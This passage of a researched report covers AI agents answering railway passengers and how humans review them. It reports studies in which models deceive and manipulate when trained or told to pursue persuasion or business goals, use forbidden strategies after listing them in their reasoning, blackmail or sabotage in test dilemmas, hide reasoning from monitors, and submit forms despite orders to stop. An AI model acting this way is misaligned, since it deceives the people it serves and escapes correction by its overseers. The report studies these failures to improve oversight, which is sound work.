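Most of this progress disappeared once the models trained on the reward for persuasion. They quickly returned to the forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the rest. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

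A penalty in the reward lasted better. The new score was

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f* − 0.3*n*

where *n* is the number of different misaligned strategies that a judge model found in the game. Each one cost as much as a loss of 30 percentage points in the juror's belief, so three of them cancelled out the largest possible gain. The next table shows the changes after 200 steps of this training. All the models also had the detailed rules.

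| Earlier training | Model | Misaligned strategies per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smaller | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| None | Larger | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Smaller | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Larger | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The combination of rules, honest examples from a stronger model and a penalty did best. The rules define what is off limits, and the penalty keeps the model from gaining reward by breaking them. The examples, taken from GPT-5.4-mini's games, help because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, and the models without examples found few honest arguments that worked well. The prosecutor's own honest games added little in the end, presumably because they showed only what it could already do.

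Honesty still made the models less persuasive. With no penalty and only the basic instructions, training had increased the shift in belief by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. An operator that cares only about persuasion would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

The penalty also worked least well on distortion of the facts, the behaviour that matters most to the railway. Most of the improvement came from a reduction in coercive strategies. The formula may be partly responsible, because it counts only whether a strategy appears in a game, so a prosecutor that has fabricated once can do it again without a larger penalty. Penalising every false claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

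Another weakness is that a single model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutor may partly have learned what that model overlooks. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of Qwen's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by penalised models, but they saw its answers before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. The pattern was similar with a DeepSeek model as the juror and with a prosecutor of 14 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a human audience or a leading commercial model.

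### Better detection and automatic checks

Wei and colleagues also tried to restore the models' ability to spot fabrications, which training had weakened. During the persuasion training, they gave the prosecutor extra practice at labelling statements about the cases as true or false. Its accuracy became nearly perfect, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalised models used fewer misaligned strategies but did not become significantly better at spotting fabrications.

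This is probably because the extra practice didn't change the reward for persuasion. The prosecutor was rewarded for correctly labelling a false statement in one exercise and for convincing the juror with a false statement in another. A detector can do more good when it is separate from the agent that writes the messages and can stop them from being sent.

Wei and colleagues found that a judge model could not reliably detect fabrications when simply asked to find them. They got usable results by having the model match the argument against a numbered list of evidence, then list every named person, object, document, date or quantity missing from the evidence. A railway could check answers against its timetable and delay data in much the same way. This would catch an invented reopening time but miss an answer that misleads by leaving something out.

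False alarms are another problem when most messages are accurate. Suppose 2% of the rail agent's 400 daily answers contain a fabrication, and a checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the accurate answers. It would flag about 27 answers a day, only seven of them with a fabrication. The railway could block all 27 and leave 20 passengers without an accurate answer, or have a person approve or reject each one.

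### A business reason to lie

The Old Bailey prosecutor received a reward for every successful argument, whereas a customer service agent may get only a line in its instructions about what the company would prefer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in this situation on 112 cases involving refunds, cancelled subscriptions, insurance claims and similar disputes. In 64 of them, a written policy or law supported the customer's position.

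Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They scored the conversation only if the model answered correctly, so ignorance could not explain a false denial. The model then received a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, the note said that cash refunds counted against the agent's record and that it should avoid giving one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note didn't mention lying, but that wording comes close to permitting it.

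The table shows how often selected models made a false claim, as a share of scored cases, first with the business note and then with an explicit order to deceive. The simulated customer began with medium trust.

| Model | Business note | Order to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 37.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.5% |
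| Grok 4.3 | 23.4% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Without the business note or an order to lie, the models with reported figures made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. The business note alone therefore made some models lie often, while others still hardly lied. For an operator that can't train a model, choosing the right one may be the most effective constraint, and it requires only a test like this before purchase. A model that is honest under a business goal may still lie when told to, as MiniMax's did.

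Some of the false claims were about invented fees or deadlines, which the opening question didn't cover, rather than denials of what the customer was owed. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the agent never mentioned the customer's real entitlement, the average rate across 15 models with the business note was 14.7% instead of 21.9%.

Customers did not reliably catch the lies. With the 11 models that lied most, customers who started out suspicious caught 72% of the lies and trusting customers caught 32%, though the models lied about equally often to both. If the railway judged its agent by complaints about compensation, it would mostly hear from passengers who check the rules. The customers were themselves language models, so the percentages may not apply to people.

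The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, on its own conversations, using either those that ended as the company preferred (business-directed training) or those that ended with the customer getting what they were owed (honesty-directed training). In new cases with the business note, honesty-directed training reduced the rate of lying from 51% to 40%, and the margin of error puts the drop between 3 and 18 points. Business-directed training left the rate almost unchanged, at 52%.

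This experiment does not show that training for business results is harmless. Only 10% of the original conversations ended as the company wanted, while 49% ended in the customer's favour, so the business-directed model had far fewer examples to learn from. An agent can also withhold a refund without lying, so this reward was less closely tied to false claims than the one in the Old Bailey game. The training was also light, and a version with reinforcement learning ran for only 50 steps and changed the rate by two points in either direction, which could easily be chance.

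The Llama model's drop in lying after honesty training also needs confirmation, because it was the only clear change in 14 comparisons of lying rates. If none of the training had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one such result. Lying also fell in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 21% to 17% or 18%, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Even after training, the Llama model lied in two cases out of five.

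One result suggests that tests should measure how often lies succeed as well as how often the model lies. After training on conversations selected either for lying or for honesty, the model's lies succeeded about 77% of the time in ordinary conversations without a business note, up from 41%. Because the rate rose with both selections, practice with these conversations may have made the model more convincing in general. The margins of error are very wide, from 11 to more than 60 points.

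### What the model providers' rules cover

A railway that rents a commercial model also gets whatever constraints its provider has trained into it. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec limits what developers can tell a model to do. Under it, according to CNA, models should be open about what they do and don't know and help people make their own decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model decides for itself what people really want and acts on that.

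The document also says that a model acting as an agent should support human oversight and correction, point out signs of its own misalignment, and not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. The false tip that another company's model sent to the Philadelphia police shows why this is sensible. However, Infobae reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override principles at that level.

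In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where not having a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Honesty is close to a firm rule, since Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The honesty section, which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also requires Claude not to manipulate people.

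Claude is meant to help operators, users and Anthropic. Anthropic says its own specific guidelines take priority over general helpfulness and should never conflict with the constitution. An operator can therefore ask Claude to draw attention to a fare rise, but under these rules that goal doesn't justify deceiving passengers. The wording about people Claude is interacting with clearly covers a passenger who gets a reply, but less clearly covers readers of a press release that Claude drafts and someone else publishes.

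Both documents describe intended behavior, and the deception tests show how far actual behavior can differ from it. Claude Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, five months after the constitution, and still followed orders to deceive customers in more than a third of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, almost never did. The railway would need to test the particular model to judge an agent's honesty, because the provider's principles aren't enough evidence.

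The provider's rules also can't control what an operator does with the model's output. Even if only one of the rail agent's ten drafts breaks the rules, the railway's own software may select that draft because of its predicted engagement.

### How far value training carries over

No provider can train a model on every situation a railway's agent will meet, so honest behaviour has to carry over from the training examples to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of tests.

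The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

A different kind of training used examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model had no temptation of its own to resist in these examples, but its behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved to the same level with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

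For the railway, this suggests that examples should include reasons. A sample reply such as "we don't know yet when the line will reopen" might teach more if accompanied by an explanation of what a passenger could lose by relying on a guess. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test public communication, and blackmail in a fictional office is very different from an overconfident post about a signal failure.

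Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training survived later reinforcement learning, whereas Wei and colleagues' honest examples lost most of their effect in the Old Bailey experiment. Different rewards probably explain this. The later training in the Anthropic experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the examples, while the prosecutor's training rewarded persuasion by any means. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning reward hacking where its training encourages it. Anthropic similarly warns that its experiments with automated alignment research did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

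Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Alignment training often generalises poorly, Lindsey wrote, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their better methods are exceptions to this common failure to generalise, and so far the evidence for them comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

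Lindsey also says that bad behaviour is getting harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Written reasoning can also mislead, as in the Old Bailey games where the prosecutor listed the rules correctly and then broke them.

Even an agent's name can affect how well its training carries over. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They suspect that the different name weakened the model's link to the character that safety training had shaped. Companies routinely give their agents names and personalities that suit the brand, so a railway should test its agent under the name and instructions that passengers will see.

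## Studies of human review and where to place it

Even a carefully chosen model will sometimes write something false, and the railway's own software may then select it for publication. People can intervene at several points, from setting the agent's goal to reading its logs. Nobody has tested most of the proposed review points on public messages. Experiments on human review mainly involve programming and web tasks, and in one of them people missed most of the hidden errors while feeling confident in their work.

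### Review points from the goal to the log

Human review can start before the agent writes anything, when someone approves its goal and metric. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that agents need more oversight of this kind. They say that approving every action removes the reason for having an agent, and that watching only overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up gradually. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items an hour for the leader of a research group. She writes down rules, values and when the agent must pass a message to her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

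For the railway, the most important decision of this kind is to publish whichever of ten drafts has the highest predicted engagement. A single approval of this rule covers all 146,000 answers the agent publishes in a year, and checking the replies later can't make up for a poor choice of metric. Before approving the rule, a manager could ask what a bad answer with a high score would look like, such as a confident guess about when a line will reopen.

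The railway could also limit the agent's topics and permissions. It could let the agent answer questions about platforms and departure times but not about injuries, strikes or legal claims, and let it post replies but not delete posts or offer refunds. Software can enforce permissions, which is safer than relying on instructions, since Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted several forms despite instructions to stop. Topic limits are harder to enforce because a passenger may mention an injury at the end of a question about platforms.

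Some messages need a person's approval before they go out. In *AI Guardrails That Protect Trust Without Slowing Communications*, an article in PRSA's magazine, Tsipursky (2026) says the organisation should name the reviewer, the source to check against and the questions to answer before release, because telling employees to "check the output" is not enough. For a crisis response, the reviewer would compare the draft with the incident log, legal guidance, the approved facts and the leadership's latest decision.

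Proposals differ on which messages need approval. The Bulleit Group (2026), a PR firm, promotes its policy as a standard for the industry. Bagdade and Skogrand (2026), in *AI Can Act. Communicators Are Still Accountable*, explain PRSA's advice on agents to its Minnesota members. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is a technical framework for agents that operate software as a person would.

| Proposal | What people must approve |
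|---|---|
| Tsipursky | Everything before publication, with crisis statements entirely under human control |
| The Bulleit Group | All external communications, but not routine internal research |
| Bagdade and Skogrand | Whatever the organisation has decided needs approval before an agent speaks for it |
| *Securing Computer-Use Agents* | Actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope |
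| Baum and colleagues | Messages that meet conditions fixed in advance, such as a high level of uncertainty |

Under the first two proposals, the rail agent could not answer any passenger without human involvement. The other three allow automatic replies, but someone has to set the limits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* requires the operator to choose a level of oversight for external messages explicitly, but doesn't prescribe which one. A reply about tonight's last train may look routine but be irreversible in practice, because a passenger who misses the train can't go back and catch it.

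Staff can read a random sample of automatic replies after they are sent. This shows how common mistakes are and whether the approval rules cover the right messages, but it happens too late to stop the mistakes it finds.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists four requirements for a checkpoint: a limit on the agent's authority, a trigger that reflects the risk, an independent basis for the person's judgement, and the power to halt the action. A dashboard that only displays the agent's posts does not provide the power to halt them. If the rail agent publishes its 400 answers over a 16-hour day, or 25 an hour, a two-hour delay in stopping it means 50 more answers. The railway could let any member of the duty staff pause the agent without asking a manager, and have software pause it after two confirmed wrong departure times within an hour.

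If an agent has given 30 passengers the same wrong reopening time, staff need to find all 30 replies and send each person a correction. They also need to remove the wrong reply from the agent's examples, or the agent may repeat the mistake the next day.

The last review point is the log, where staff can trace how a mistake happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining errors as a distinct part of human oversight. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of chronologically, and adding evidence such as screenshots or short replays. The rail agent's log should also keep the nine rejected drafts and all ten engagement scores. Staff could then check whether winning drafts contain more overstatements than losing ones, which they couldn't learn from the published replies alone.

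### Reading every reply or only the riskier ones

To check a reply properly, a reviewer has to open the delay data as well as read the text. If this takes two minutes per reply, checking all 400 replies takes 13.3 hours of work a day. If 20 of the replies are faulty and reviewers catch 70% of them, six faulty replies still go out.

Now suppose software sends the 100 riskier replies to reviewers and publishes the other 300 directly. The 100 contain 16 of the 20 faults. Reviewers spend four minutes on each reply and catch 85% of those faults. This takes 6.7 hours, half as long as before. They miss between two and three faults, and the other four are published unread, so the total is again about six.

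All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the sorting. If *s* is the number of faults among the 100 replies that people read, then

faults published = 20 − 0.85*s*

| Faults among the 100 reviewed replies | Faults published |
|---|---|
| 5 (no better than random sorting) | 15.8 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 6.4 |
| 18 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 |

To do at least as well as reading everything, the sorting has to send reviewers between 16 and 17 of the 20 faults. That is difficult because sorting by topic would catch replies about injuries or compensation but not an invented platform number, which looks like a real one. If a language model does the sorting, it may also miss the same kinds of fault as the model that wrote the replies.

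*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in US food-benefit payments. It compares human review of only the cases an AI system flags with an arrangement that adds some ordinary review of the remaining cases. When the AI detected a smaller share of errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with AI-flagged review alone and 25 reached it with both kinds. When the AI caught every error except the types it could not detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review therefore made the results depend less on how well the AI detected errors.

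The railway could use some of the time it saves in the same way. Reading 30 of the 300 routine replies a day, at two minutes each, takes one hour. Over 30 days, reviewers would read 900 replies and catch eight or nine of the roughly 12 faulty ones. If they found 30 instead, the sorting would be marking far more faulty replies as routine than the railway had assumed.

It could also use all the saved time to have a second person read the riskier replies. Two people who each catch 85% of faults would together catch nearly 98% if their mistakes were independent. The total time would again be 13.3 hours, but only about four faulty replies would go out instead of six. Almost all of those four would be in the unread pile, which the second reader wouldn't see either. The second reader would need to work without seeing the first one's verdict, since knowing that a colleague has approved a reply makes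 it easier to approve it again.

Whether a review is worth the time depends on the harm it prevents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit in an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs about companies' accounts. The instructions priced looking up one line at three minutes and a missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so it paid off when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error. For a reviewer who misses some faults, a check is worthwhile when

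*p* × *c* × *h* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that a reply is faulty, *c* is the share of faults the reviewer catches, *h* is the harm from publishing a fault, measured in minutes of staff time, and *t* is the time the check takes. For the riskier replies, with *p* at 16%, checking pays if a published fault does more harm than about half an hour of work. For the 300 routine ones, at two minutes each and a catch rate of 70%, the threshold is over three and a half hours. A railway that counts only its own costs may decide that neither is worth checking. A passenger stranded overnight would choose differently.

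In the same experiment, the AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first look-up was the most useful because the reviewer chose the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict. The experiment did not test people, but if human reviewers behave similarly, a quick check of the most suspicious claim is much better than none, though it can't replace a full check.

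### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even attentive reviewers. If a draft states that the 18:40 train leaves from platform 3, the reviewer may look for spelling mistakes but not check the platform data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also discuss anchoring, in which people who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. The usual arrangement, in which the agent drafts and a person approves, makes both more likely.

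Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check an agent's work. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six small programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, passed the available tests despite a hidden defect in two, and visibly failed those tests in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

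Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking the railway's reviewers whether they are sure would therefore reveal little. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, because these were higher than usual on tasks where they caught the defect.

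They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that careful checking takes time, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. The difference doesn't show that reviewers will find more defects if they are given twice as long.

Knowledge of programming also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds for public communication, the railway should choose reviewers who know its network and fare rules over those who know the most about AI.

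The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better after seeing a visible failure than before. The result is still worrying for the railway, where a reviewer reading every reply would see an average of 19 sound ones between faults.

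Across both rounds, participants resolved 39% of hidden defects. If the railway's reviewers read all 400 replies and did no better, they would miss 12 faulty ones instead of six. Their rate could be much higher, because a two-sentence reply is easier to check than a computer program. It could also be lower, because participants knew that researchers were recording them, wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze, and had only six tasks to do.

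### Skill and willingness to object

A reviewer can miss errors either because they are hard to see or because stopping a message seems unwelcome. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate these causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error on the same evidence. In the standard model, sensitivity is

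*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of faulty replies that the reviewer stops, *F* is the share of sound replies that the reviewer stops by mistake, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The next table shows three reviewers with the same sensitivity, about 2.2, who read all 400 of the railway's replies. The numbers are again invented.

| Attitude | Sound replies stopped | Faulty replies stopped | Faulty replies published |
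|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 4 of 380 (1%) | 44% | 11 |
| Intermediate | 19 of 380 (5%) | 70% | 6 |
| Quick to object | 57 of 380 (15%) | 87% | 3 |

A manager who complains about delays could move a reviewer from the second row to the first without changing what the reviewer can see. The PRSA and Baylor panel described this kind of pressure. A general instruction to be more careful has the opposite effect, and 57 passengers a day would wait for sound replies. Showing reviewers the live delay data next to each draft could improve their sensitivity, so that they stop more faulty replies without stopping more sound ones.

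Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to detecting unfairness, which requires a standard of fairness. Suppose the rail agent answers passengers with many followers before anyone else. Every reply may be accurate and polite, so a person who reads them one at a time has no reason to stop any of them. A reviewer can detect the unfairness only by comparing waiting times, and only if the railway has decided that follower counts shouldn't affect them. For this kind of problem, reviewing the agent's goal and logs is more useful than approving individual messages.

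They explain what researchers should measure, but they don't establish how large the effects are for people who check public messages. A railway that records only the faults its reviewers catch can't tell a skilled reviewer from one who stops nearly everything, so it also needs to record the replies that reviewers wrongly stop.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over months or years, people who only check a machine's work may also lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation.

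At the railway, an employee who used to answer passengers would know that replacement buses leave from the far side of a certain station. After a year of approving the agent's drafts, the employee may no longer notice when one gives the wrong side. Someone hired after the railway started using the agent may never have learned where the buses leave from.

Their paper draws on decades of automation research, more recent studies of AI use and programmers' accounts of their own declining attention, but it contains no new experiment. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, though this does not show that they had become worse at checking. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, however, caught more defects in the second round, after seeing their first-round results. That suggests feedback can help, although practice may explain the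 gain, and a single session can't reveal a slow loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If an agent learns from approvals, a tired reviewer who passes anything fluent teaches it to write fluent drafts that are easy to skim, and approval becomes another proxy metric. Hamilton's Reply Desk learns from his edits, but even that feedback is useful only while he reads the drafts closely, since he may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because he is busy.

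Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these are necessary but point out that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

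A third objection is that better-behaved models will make human review unnecessary. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the railway, since the best models in the customer service tests almost never lied when given a business goal. As faults become rarer, each hour of checking prevents fewer of them. But a rare fault is harder for a bored reviewer to notice, and an honest model can still repeat a wrong time if the delay data is faulty.

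### Plans, interventions and false assurance

Some evidence supports putting more effort into the early review points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise web agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action became visible, people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting it. Participants' comments suggested that controls helped only if people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

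For the railway, this suggests that agreeing on topics and limits beforehand may prevent more trouble than a large stop button. The button is still needed because some problematic actions will still occur. Chen and colleagues studied individual users supervising web tasks, where a plan may cover most of what the agent will do. A rail agent can't plan its replies before passengers write to it, so the closest equivalent to a plan is a set of rules for types of messages.

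*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found that some people already work this way. The 17 experienced software developers interviewed described setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A sample this small can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. This is risky, as the Old Bailey prosecutor showed when it listed the forbidden strategies and then used them.

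Ben Green doubts that organisations should rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can justify a questionable algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and can later blame that person when something goes wrong.

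Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. Before launching the agent, the railway's managers would have to show that reviewers can catch an invented reopening time, instead of adding a reviewer afterwards to reassure people, as is usual.

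His argument concerns government decisions, where an error can deprive someone of a benefit or their freedom. Most replies about trains matter much less, and a railway may reasonably accept some errors to answer quickly. But his point about blame applies directly. An employee who has two minutes for each of 400 replies is poorly placed to prevent mistakes but very easy to blame for them. In Hindi's *Green* (2025), an article prompted by questions about online platforms, Green makes a similar observation that reviewers of automated decisions often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

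In a report on automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor also judges human oversight by its results, defining it as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). By this standard, the railway would have to show that its reviewer reduced the number of faulty replies reaching passengers. A record that someone clicked "approve" 400 times would not show this.

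### Making review more reliable

One remedy is to ask for fewer reviews and choose more carefully what gets reviewed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending a person too many actions to review can reduce safety. In the rail example, suppose that fatigue lowers the catch rate to 40% when staff read all 400 replies. They would stop eight of the 20 faults, compared with almost 14 when they read only the 100 riskier replies. The paper also points out that an attacker could flood reviewers with requests. For example, someone could send the railway hundreds of messages that trigger a review before trying to get a false statement through.

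Grouping similar replies can also save reviewers' attention. If a signal failure produces 30 similar questions, checking each answer separately for two minutes takes an hour. A reviewer who spends five minutes confirming the facts, then 30 seconds comparing each reply with them, would finish in 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such batch review, along with automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. However, one mistake in the shared facts would affect all 30 replies.

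Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, enough information, self-control and suitable intentions. A rail employee who needs the marketing manager's permission to hold a reply lacks the power to change the outcome, and one whose bonus depends on response times may lack suitable intentions. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from approval, and remove targets for the volume of output. The reviewers in the Zurich experiment on Reddit lacked this independence.

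Reviews can also fail because reviewers have too little time. The railway could set a maximum number of reviews per shift and delay routine replies when reviewers reach it. The same EDPS report recommends appropriate and sufficient time for review, and Tsipursky advises teams to track review time and factual corrections alongside speed. An employee who approves 100 of the riskier replies in two hours has spent an average of 72 seconds on each, rather than the planned four minutes. But review time is also a proxy metric. If managers reward long reviews, staff can leave a draft open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

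Another way to reduce anchoring is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the draft. The employee would read the passenger's question, look up and write down the main facts, and then open the agent's reply. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This method therefore suits a statement about an accident better than a question about bicycle spaces. Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular shifts without the agent could help preserve attention and skill. For example, a railway could have each reviewer answer passengers unaided one morning a week.

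The railway tests whether any of this works by secretly adding known errors to the queue. Software blocks them from going out, whatever the reviewer decides. At four minutes each, five a day would add 20 minutes of work and produce 100 test cases in 20 working days. If reviewers caught 70 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%.

The result also helps estimate how many real faults got through. If reviewers caught 56 real faults in the same period and 70% of the planted ones, the queue probably contained about 56/0.7 = 80 real faults, so about 24 went out. The estimate works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An obviously wrong date would make the reviewers look better than they are. Regular planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, which is good for passengers but makes the measured rate a poor guide to how well people review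 without planted errors.

None of the experiments described here tested these remedies on people who approve public messages. Planted errors have been used in other kinds of monitoring, and Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research for most of their proposals, but the results of that research may not carry over to press offices. Tsipursky's advice comes from the communication profession and includes no trial. Baum and colleagues discuss an agent that answers correspondence, but only as an example in a philosophical argument.

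A railway could run a useful trial with its own staff by randomly assigning drafts to an ordinary review or to one in which the reviewer looks up the facts first, and planting similar errors in both groups. If the true catch rates were 70% and 85%, it would need about 120 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it planted five a day in each group, the trial would take 24 working days.

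## Professional codes and laws on who must answer

Better review would still let some false replies through, and someone would have to answer for them. Professional codes mostly hold communicators responsible, while laws mostly hold companies responsible. These codes and laws state what people must do, but they don't show whether following them keeps false messages from the public.

Suppose a long-distance train in the EU breaks down and arrives 75 minutes late. A passenger asks under one of the railway's posts whether she can claim compensation. The railway's AI agent chooses the reply with the highest predicted engagement from ten drafts and posts it without anyone at the railway reading it first. The reply wrongly says that compensation starts at two hours. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on rail passengers' rights, a delay of 60 to 119 minutes normally entitles her to a quarter of the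 fare, which is €10 on a €40 ticket.

### What the profession asks

PRSA revised its longer guide, *Promise & Pitfalls*, in 2025 and issued ESA-22, an advisory on AI agents, in 2026. PR News' *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*, written by a PRSA board member who worked on the guide, describes the revised version. The Global Alliance's *Responsible AI Principles for the PR and Communication Profession* (2025) sets out seven principles, which member organisations reaffirmed in the Venice Pledge of May 2025. IPRA adopted guidelines in 2023, and its Gold Paper 19, *Ethical Standards and Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Verčič, Selaković and colleagues, 2025), proposed further standards. The newest text is the Abuja Declaration on Responsible Communication, which came out of the World Public Relations Forum in Nigeria in November 2026. Downs (2026) interviewed the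 man who led the work on the declaration and lists its principles in *Abuja Declaration*.

| Text | Approval | Disclosure of AI | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA-22 | Where the organisation decides it is needed | When AI deals with audiences | PRSA members |
| *Promise & Pitfalls* | Human review of AI-drafted press releases | When AI's role could affect trust or understanding | PR practitioners |
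| Global Alliance principles | Human oversight in general | When and how AI is involved | Member organisations and the wider profession |
| IPRA guidelines and Gold Paper 19 | Human fact-checking, and verification before AI acts | All AI content | IPRA members, and practitioners worldwide |
| Abuja Declaration | A named person signs off | AI-generated content | Communicators worldwide |

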